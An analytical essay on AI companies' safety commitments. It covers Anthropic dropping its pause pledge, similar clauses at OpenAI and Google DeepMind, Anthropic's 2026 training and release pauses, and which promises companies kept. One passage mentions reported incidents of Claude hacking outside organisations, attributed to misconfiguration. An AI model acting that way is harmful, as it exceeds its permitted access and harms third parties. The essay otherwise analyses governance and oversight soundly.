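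Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Previously, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The two policies lead to the same result when everyone can see what rivals are doing. When nobody can tell, the old policy required a pause, while the new one lets the company continue development.

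Suppose that in 20% of cases there is clear evidence that rivals are careful, in 30% there is clear evidence that at least one is careless, and in the other 50% there is no clear evidence either way. If Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready and it had no clear lead, it would have had to pause in 70% of cases under the second version, but only 20% under the third. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

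### Whether Anthropic was right to drop it

Anthropic's main argument was that the risk to the public depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, with safety on both sides. It also fits the two-company game, in which a company that keeps its promise alone gets the lowest payoff. But Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

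Dropping the promise early was more honest than waiting until a model failed a test and then changing the rule. It also means nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have kept the promise when doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. If an admission can cost months of revenue, staff have a reason to decide that an ambiguous test result falls just short. Any promise has this problem when the company that would lose money by keeping it also judges when it applies. But this is an equally good reason to let someone outside the company judge, which would have kept the promise and removed much of the incentive to understate results.

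Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has defended the change. He regarded the original policy as a first attempt at a new kind of risk management and expected it to change fundamentally. In his earlier writing on such policies, he had discussed escape clauses and hoped mainly to build support for regulation, which now looked unlikely to be strong enough. He also said that meeting even the existing security standard had taken enormous effort and that no one could currently meet the highest one.

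The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic had presented the policy as binding. One says employees told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Others say people made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause alone, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

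Outsiders can't check private conversations, but the documents they can check support the critics on the 2023 policy, which ordinary competition could not have suspended. The critics' case is weaker after October 2024, because anyone who read the footnote could see that the promise depended on what rivals did. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the "public commitment" and kept the exception in a footnote. The opening sentence misled people who relied on it, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

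Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought a pause had always been unlikely, and that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They also valued the new information about internal models. But Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", and they expected the change to make it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

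Williams and Freund compare three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise that it could realistically keep, such as a six-week pause whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund suggest other less demanding promises, including minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals and board approval for releases above a certain level of capability.

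### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this, announce that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

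These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but the last one sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards would score 10 on some scale and a rival releases a model with safeguards scoring 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the rival. The requirement not to add to overall risk gives more protection, although OpenAI decides whether it has complied.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warns that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. Anthropic's version 3.0 had the same main idea a year later, but drew much more criticism. Google lost less trust because it had never made such a firm promise, but promising little from the start doesn't make a company safer than one that promises more and then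 retreats to the same position.

| Policy | What others must do | What the company may or must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Create an extreme emergency | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Fall clearly behind, or all show strong safety | Must delay its most capable models if its own case for safety falls short |
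| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must keep them above the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar safeguards | May not adopt some of its own |

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing and start helping. Here a rival's success would require the company to stop competing rather than free it to continue. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong incentive to conclude that none do.

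### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

Anthropic kept revising its policy after February. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, still included the appendix on competitors. The policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research became important that autumn. Version 3.0 had set this threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

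On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

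Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement somewhat supports Anthropic's argument that a company will admit more when the consequences of admitting it are milder. But it came only after an outside evaluator had published similar findings, and METR's complaint about August suggests that Anthropic had been slow to acknowledge the trend even when doing so would not have required a pause.

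Under version 2.2, a model that reached this level would have required security against state-backed thieves. Anthropic would have had to pause if that security wasn't ready, unless it used the escape clause. Under version 3.0, reaching this level mainly led to further security and monitoring goals, and to outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report.

On November 30, Amodei announced several delays, which news reports sometimes confused. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats six weeks as the delay to the public release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei applies the six weeks to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The pause in general release has no fixed length.

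| What Anthropic held back | Why | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse weren't good enough | Until they improve |
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft | January at the earliest |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date given |
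| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | To try out a limit on AI improving AI | 14 days after training |

The release pause leaves Anthropic's existing models on sale, and the company continued its other research while pretraining waited. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic might extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January.

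### What a pause shows without a promise

In some ways the November delays resemble what the old policy would have required. Anthropic held back training because it wanted better security, and releases because it wanted better safeguards against misuse. But Anthropic chose the standard for these delays itself and can decide at any time that it has been met.

A voluntary pause can be better evidence of what a company's leaders want than a promised one. A company that pauses because it promised to may only be trying to avoid embarrassment, whereas Anthropic could have carried on without breaking its word. But a voluntary pause is weaker evidence of what the company will do next time, because the company can choose a time when it has little to lose by pausing, while a promise also applies when it has the most to lose.

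How much the pause should change anyone's mind therefore depends on how much the company had to lose by pausing. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to put safety first or to mainly want to look careful. If, with little to lose, the first kind of company would pause 90% of the time and the second 60%, a pause raises the chance that the company puts safety first from 50% to only 60%. If, with a lot to lose, the first would pause 60% of the time and the second 5%, a pause raises that chance from 50% to 92%.

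Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates a much smaller effect. In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, delaying pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because other research continues during the delay, and the delayed model can benefit from it.

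These estimates measure different things. A delay could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue but barely affect when dangerous AI arrives, in which case it would be a good costly signal but a poor safety measure. Investors, however, don't seem to have expected much of a loss. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which added roughly $1.5 billion to each founder's holding at the November 20 price. Other news may have contributed, including rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

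Anthropic also had reasons to want good publicity. Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. That seems plausible if the pause was an outright lie, but less so if it was a real delay that happened to fit Anthropic's schedule.

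The six-week pause weakens one reading of version 3.0, that competition prevents Anthropic from slowing down unless its rivals do too. January will be a better test, particularly if a rival releases a stronger model while Anthropic's classifiers still fall short.

### Plans to slow down together

A company that describes the problem as one of collective action should be asking for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument implied. Anthropic has since done more. In June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, it called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Amodei and two other co-founders signed the July employee letter on pacing AI development, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours, and Fortune (2026) reports that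 some in the industry saw the two companies' training pauses that summer as a direct result.

Those pauses suggest that rivals may sometimes follow one another, at least when they lose little by it. Fortune describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one leading company test how far rivals would follow by stopping its frontier training, moving the staff to alignment and products, and resuming if nobody else pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, two racing companies each earn 1 point a year. A company that pauses alone for six weeks earns nothing during that time. If its rival then joins, each earns at a rate of 3 points a year for the other 46 weeks. Otherwise, the company returns to a rate of 1. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that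 the rival joins is more than about 7%. That chance would have to be higher if losing six weeks left the company permanently behind.

Irving also disputes that conditional pauses are easier for companies to accept. If a company promises to pause only if others do, it has to act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and why, which companies don't usually do. A company that pauses unconditionally can define the pause to suit its own projects and teams.

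The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Irving was answering, would prefer every company and government to agree on a pause. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he gives his second choice, an agreement among the companies most concerned about alignment. Such an agreement would leave less careful companies free to catch up. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since it generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

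Legislation could avoid both problems within one country. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company can use a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic's own trial wait is only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

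Lifland estimates that even a 14-day wait would have a larger effect than the pretraining delay if Anthropic applied it throughout a period of rapid progress. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain.

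Lifland would rather have the government limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei is open to such limits but prefers to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities, because that rewards companies for making AI safer. The choice partly depends on what a regulator can check. Enforcing a limit on computing power is largely a matter of measurement, but deciding whether a company's safeguards are good enough takes the kind of judgment that Anthropic said its own staff had an incentive to get wrong.

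An American law would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, and wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an international agreement. The United States and China would then face the same problem as the companies, but no government could fine them for breaking the agreement.

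## What AI companies have given up, and which promises they kept

If the costly-signal explanation is right, an AI company that has given up revenue for safety is more likely to keep its safety commitments later. AI companies have now given up some contracts, sales and months of lead over rivals. Whether those sacrifices predict later behavior depends partly on when the company takes the loss.

### Costs already paid and tied hands

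In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can convince others that it will fight. It can sink costs, for example by paying to move troops to a border, and the money is gone whatever it does next. Or it can tie its hands, for example by publicly promising to defend an ally. Its own voters will then punish it if it backs down, but the promise does it no harm if it keeps its word.

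Suppose a company could earn $10 million by breaking a safety promise that it spent $8 million keeping last year. The $8 million is gone either way, so a company that cares only about profit would break the promise. But if it had signed a contract to pay $12 million for breaking the promise, it would lose $2 million by doing so, and even a company with no interest in safety would keep its word.

The company's leaders still gave up 8 points to keep the promise, so it must have been worth at least that much to them. If it still is, they will turn down an offer of 5 points to break it. But they may accept an offer of 15, and new leaders may value the promise at less than 8. A past sacrifice therefore helps predict future conduct only by showing what the leaders wanted at the time, whereas a penalty for breaking the promise applies whatever they want now.

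In Fearon's model, governments never bluff with either signal and do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. An AI company that ties its hands similarly risks having to follow a rule that turns out to be wrong.

A public promise constrains a company a little, because customers, employees and investors may punish the company for breaking it. The punishment for breaking safety promises seems to be mild. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment, and roughly $1.5 trillion nine months later. Its valuation might have grown even more if it had kept the promise, but any penalty was too small to stand out. Contracts, laws and agreements with regulators constrain a company more, provided it can't change the terms by itself.

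### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations, with no penalty for breaking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that each company had done what it promised by the end of 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers separately scored every company on each one. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

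The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3%. xAI never signed, so it has no score.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. This matters most for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. Companies averaged 17% for securing them, and eleven got zero. But companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights and good reasons not to explain how, so the low score may reflect secrecy more than poor security. The average is also slightly uncertain, because Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the eleven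 zeros but give it full marks in their detailed results, which would raise the average to 23%.

Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-made audio and images, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. The eight that make audio or images averaged 84%.

Wang and colleagues didn't estimate how hard each commitment was to keep, but several commitments combine parts that look easy with parts that look harder, so a rough comparison is possible.

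| Commitment | Easier part | Companies credited | Harder part | Companies credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Report what the model can do | 16 | Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Information sharing | Join a forum | 16 | Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Testing for dangers | Test models internally | 7 | Cover every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Research on social risks | Do some safety research | 12 | Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |

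In each pair, more companies did the easier part. Describing what a model can do also helps to sell it, while publishing safety evaluations can embarrass the company. But the pairs were hand-picked, and which part counts as easier is a matter of judgment.

Companies averaged only 34% on the bug bounty commitment, and eight scored zero, even though paying outsiders to report flaws costs a large company little. Secrecy can't explain the low scores, because a company has to advertise the reward. Companies may keep cheaper promises more often, but a low cost doesn't guarantee that they will.

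The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, and a company gives up nothing by promising what it already does.

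### Computing power and missed deadlines

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

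The promise set no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have caught up by 2027, and it hasn't published figures that would show whether it was keeping the promise. But it dissolved the team after ten months, which makes catching up seem unlikely.

The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would also have become a smaller share of the total as supply grew. If supply grew tenfold, it would be 2%. The trouble was probably that the researchers needed the chips in the first year, when OpenAI also needed them for its products. The nonprofit's board had the authority to enforce the promise, but most of its members lost their seats after trying to replace Sam Altman in November 2023.

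Companies have also missed deadlines that would have taken almost no effort to meet. Those that signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris the following February. xAI published a draft in time, but it covered only unspecified future models, and the company said a revised version would follow within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that this deadline had passed, and xAI published the new version in August. xAI also released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report, and published the report in August.

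Google was late with a document too. It made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety information about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but sixty British legislators accused it of breaking its Seoul pledge. In both cases, being on time would have meant giving up no more than some staff time or a few weeks of sales. A company may neglect a promise that is easy to keep because nobody there thinks it matters, or because nothing happens when the company is late.

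### Promises about weapons

Several AI companies have restricted military use of their technology, which makes it possible to compare similar promises under different owners and boards.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so the principles may have cost it much less than $10 billion.

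Google had therefore given up business for the pledge before removing it in February 2025. The sacrifice was evidence of what Google wanted in 2018, when many of its engineers were threatening to leave, but the pledge was just a page on its own website, and nothing bound the company to keep it. Employees had also lost influence by 2025. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins against a contract with Israel's government.

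OpenAI and Meta loosened their restrictions earlier. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, but still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. Meta's terms had prohibited military use of Llama, a model anyone could download. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Meta had probably lost little by banning military use, and it could hardly police what people did with a model on their own computers.

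Anthropic also relaxed its terms for national security customers, but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on a court opinion, that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

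President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label normally applies to adversaries such as China, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms (Canadian Lawyer, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*). OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the government's action against Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so the two companies may differ less than the dispute suggests.

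Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled for the company, writing that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

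Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

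The refusal is among the best evidence that an AI company will give up money to keep a promise. The contract was small for Anthropic, whose revenue later reached $17 billion in a single quarter, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* put the possible loss from the government's ban in the billions. Anthropic also had months to offer to accept the terms, so its sacrifice was closer to a commune's daily requirement than to a single entrance fee. The refusal may also have won it some customers and recruits, though probably nobody at the company could count on that in February.

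Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pause commitment, took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. In one week, the same leaders dropped one promise that required sacrifice and kept another. A difference in governance or staff can't explain this. Earlier sacrifices can't explain it either, since neither promise seems to have required much of Anthropic before then.

The size of the sacrifice might explain why companies kept some promises and not others, because pausing the development of new models could threaten the whole business. The promises may also have different purposes. A pause is meant to make the world safer, which it may not do if rivals carry on. But if Anthropic's aim is to take no part in mass surveillance, refusing achieves that even if OpenAI accepts. Still, Anthropic could have argued that a careful company should keep working with the Pentagon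 to influence it, much as it argues that it should stay at the frontier. And Google dropped its pledge against weapons, even though that pledge was also about its own conduct.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers started a public argument over whether the company's sacrifices outweigh the rest of what it does. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger in some ways than a rival bill, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

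Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, found this response inadequate and listed nine things that seemed at odds with Anthropic's mission. Four concerned speed: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude's lead role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two concerned Anthropic's own rules: the end of the pause commitment, and a new compliance framework with no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

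The other three concerned politics. Besides the draft bill, Calvin objected to a remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and cited a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside organizations. The letter attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and Anthropic later walked it back.

Amodei answered on October 21 with nine choices that he said had cost Anthropic commercially:

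- supporting California's SB 53
- strict safeguards against biological misuse
- delaying its Mythos models
- publishing an essay on AI policy
- refusing the Pentagon's terms
- supporting controls on chip exports
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing detailed reports on its models
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the three political matters better and took responsibility for them. He defended the changes to its rules as necessary flexibility. He said the four items about speed were ordinary business that predated his call for slower development.

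The Mythos delay is the easiest of these to estimate. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reports that Anthropic had the models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. In October, Anthropic said a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos off general sale for about four months of its eight-month lead over that model, although the partners gave Anthropic some useful publicity and other rivals may have caught up sooner.

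Amodei and Calvin were partly talking about different things. Most of Amodei's examples are sacrifices that Anthropic has already made or could stop making whenever it likes. It could relax its biological safeguards or start selling to Chinese-owned companies next month. Calvin's strongest examples concern whether anyone could stop it from doing so. Anthropic would be less constrained without the pause commitment, with a compliance framework that doesn't bind internal use, and with federal rules in place of stricter state ones. It seems to have made large sacrifices and loosened its constraints in the same year.

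SB 53 is the main exception on Amodei's list, because California can fine a company that doesn't follow its published framework. The law binds Anthropic only to whatever the current version of its framework requires. It also binds Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic gives up less by supporting it than by making the same promise alone.

The policy writer Dean Ball has raised a different objection, that choices like these also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, which would make them poor signals of commitment. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, similarly argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps soaring. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but could ruin a start-up. SB 53 doesn't fit this argument well, since its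 heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Export controls fit better, because they slow Chinese competitors.

Amodei replied that anyone can suggest an ulterior motive for any decision. That is true, but rivals' behaviour helps show whether a commercial motive is plausible. If strict biological safeguards were good for business, other companies would copy them. Instead, according to Amodei, some rivals use Anthropic's strictness as a selling point for their own models, which suggests that Anthropic loses customers over it. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

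### What seven promises can tell apart

The cases with enough detail to compare include two that already have their own explanations elsewhere, OpenAI's nonprofit control and Anthropic's pause commitment.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Who could enforce it | Did its backers stay? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Military contracts | Nobody outside management | Some left | Removed in 2025 |
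| OpenAI: nonprofit control (2019) | Harder fundraising | Two attorneys general | Mostly not | Control kept, profit cap dropped |
| OpenAI: computing power for alignment (2023) | Less for products | Nonprofit's board | No | Reportedly never delivered |
| Anthropic: pause without safeguards (2023) | Perhaps months of revenue | Board, and the trust indirectly | The founders did | Dropped in 2026 |
| Anthropic: no autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | $200 million contract, perhaps billions more | Board, and the trust indirectly | The founders did | Kept so far |
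| Meta: no military use of Llama | Probably little | Nobody outside management | Not known | Exceptions from 2024 |
| xAI: revised framework within three months (2025) | Staff time | Nobody outside management | Not known | About three months late |

Companies kept two of the seven promises, if OpenAI's nonprofit control counts as kept. Both required large sacrifices, but so did three of the broken ones, and the two promises that required the least sacrifice were broken. This is the opposite of the pattern in the White House scores, where companies more often did the easier things. But the table probably leaves out most of the kept promises that required little sacrifice, because they rarely make the news.

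No other column reliably predicts the outcome either. The only promise with an enforcer outside the company survived, which fits the governance explanation, but Anthropic kept its restrictions on the Pentagon without an outside enforcer. Among the five promises whose backers can be traced, companies kept one of the two whose backers stayed and one of the three whose backers mostly or partly left. Google gave up military business in 2018 but later dropped its pledge anyway, contrary to what the costly-signal explanation predicts, although one reversal can't refute that explanation.

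Even a perfect match between a trait and the promises companies kept would be weak evidence with only seven cases. Companies kept two of the seven, and a trait that belonged to exactly two promises would match those two by chance about 5% of the time (1 in 21). Someone who tried three unrelated traits of this kind would find at least one perfect match about 14% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, because four of the seven come from two companies.

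Selective reporting may bias this evidence more than the small number of cases does. Suppose AI companies make 100 promises and keep 80. If reporters write about half of the broken promises but only one in twenty of the kept ones, the public record will contain ten broken promises and four kept ones. Companies would appear to break 71% of their promises when they break 20%.

Judging a company by a single event is even riskier. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic, among other things, weakened its safety pledge, lost its standing with the Pentagon, and withheld its strongest model before releasing it. A critic and an admirer could each find a convincing example in those six months.

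A fairer test would start from a full list of promises, written down before anyone knew which ones would become hard to keep. The White House study has such a list, but its only scores are from the end of 2024. Scoring the same 30 indicators again would show which practices companies have since abandoned, including any that journalists missed.
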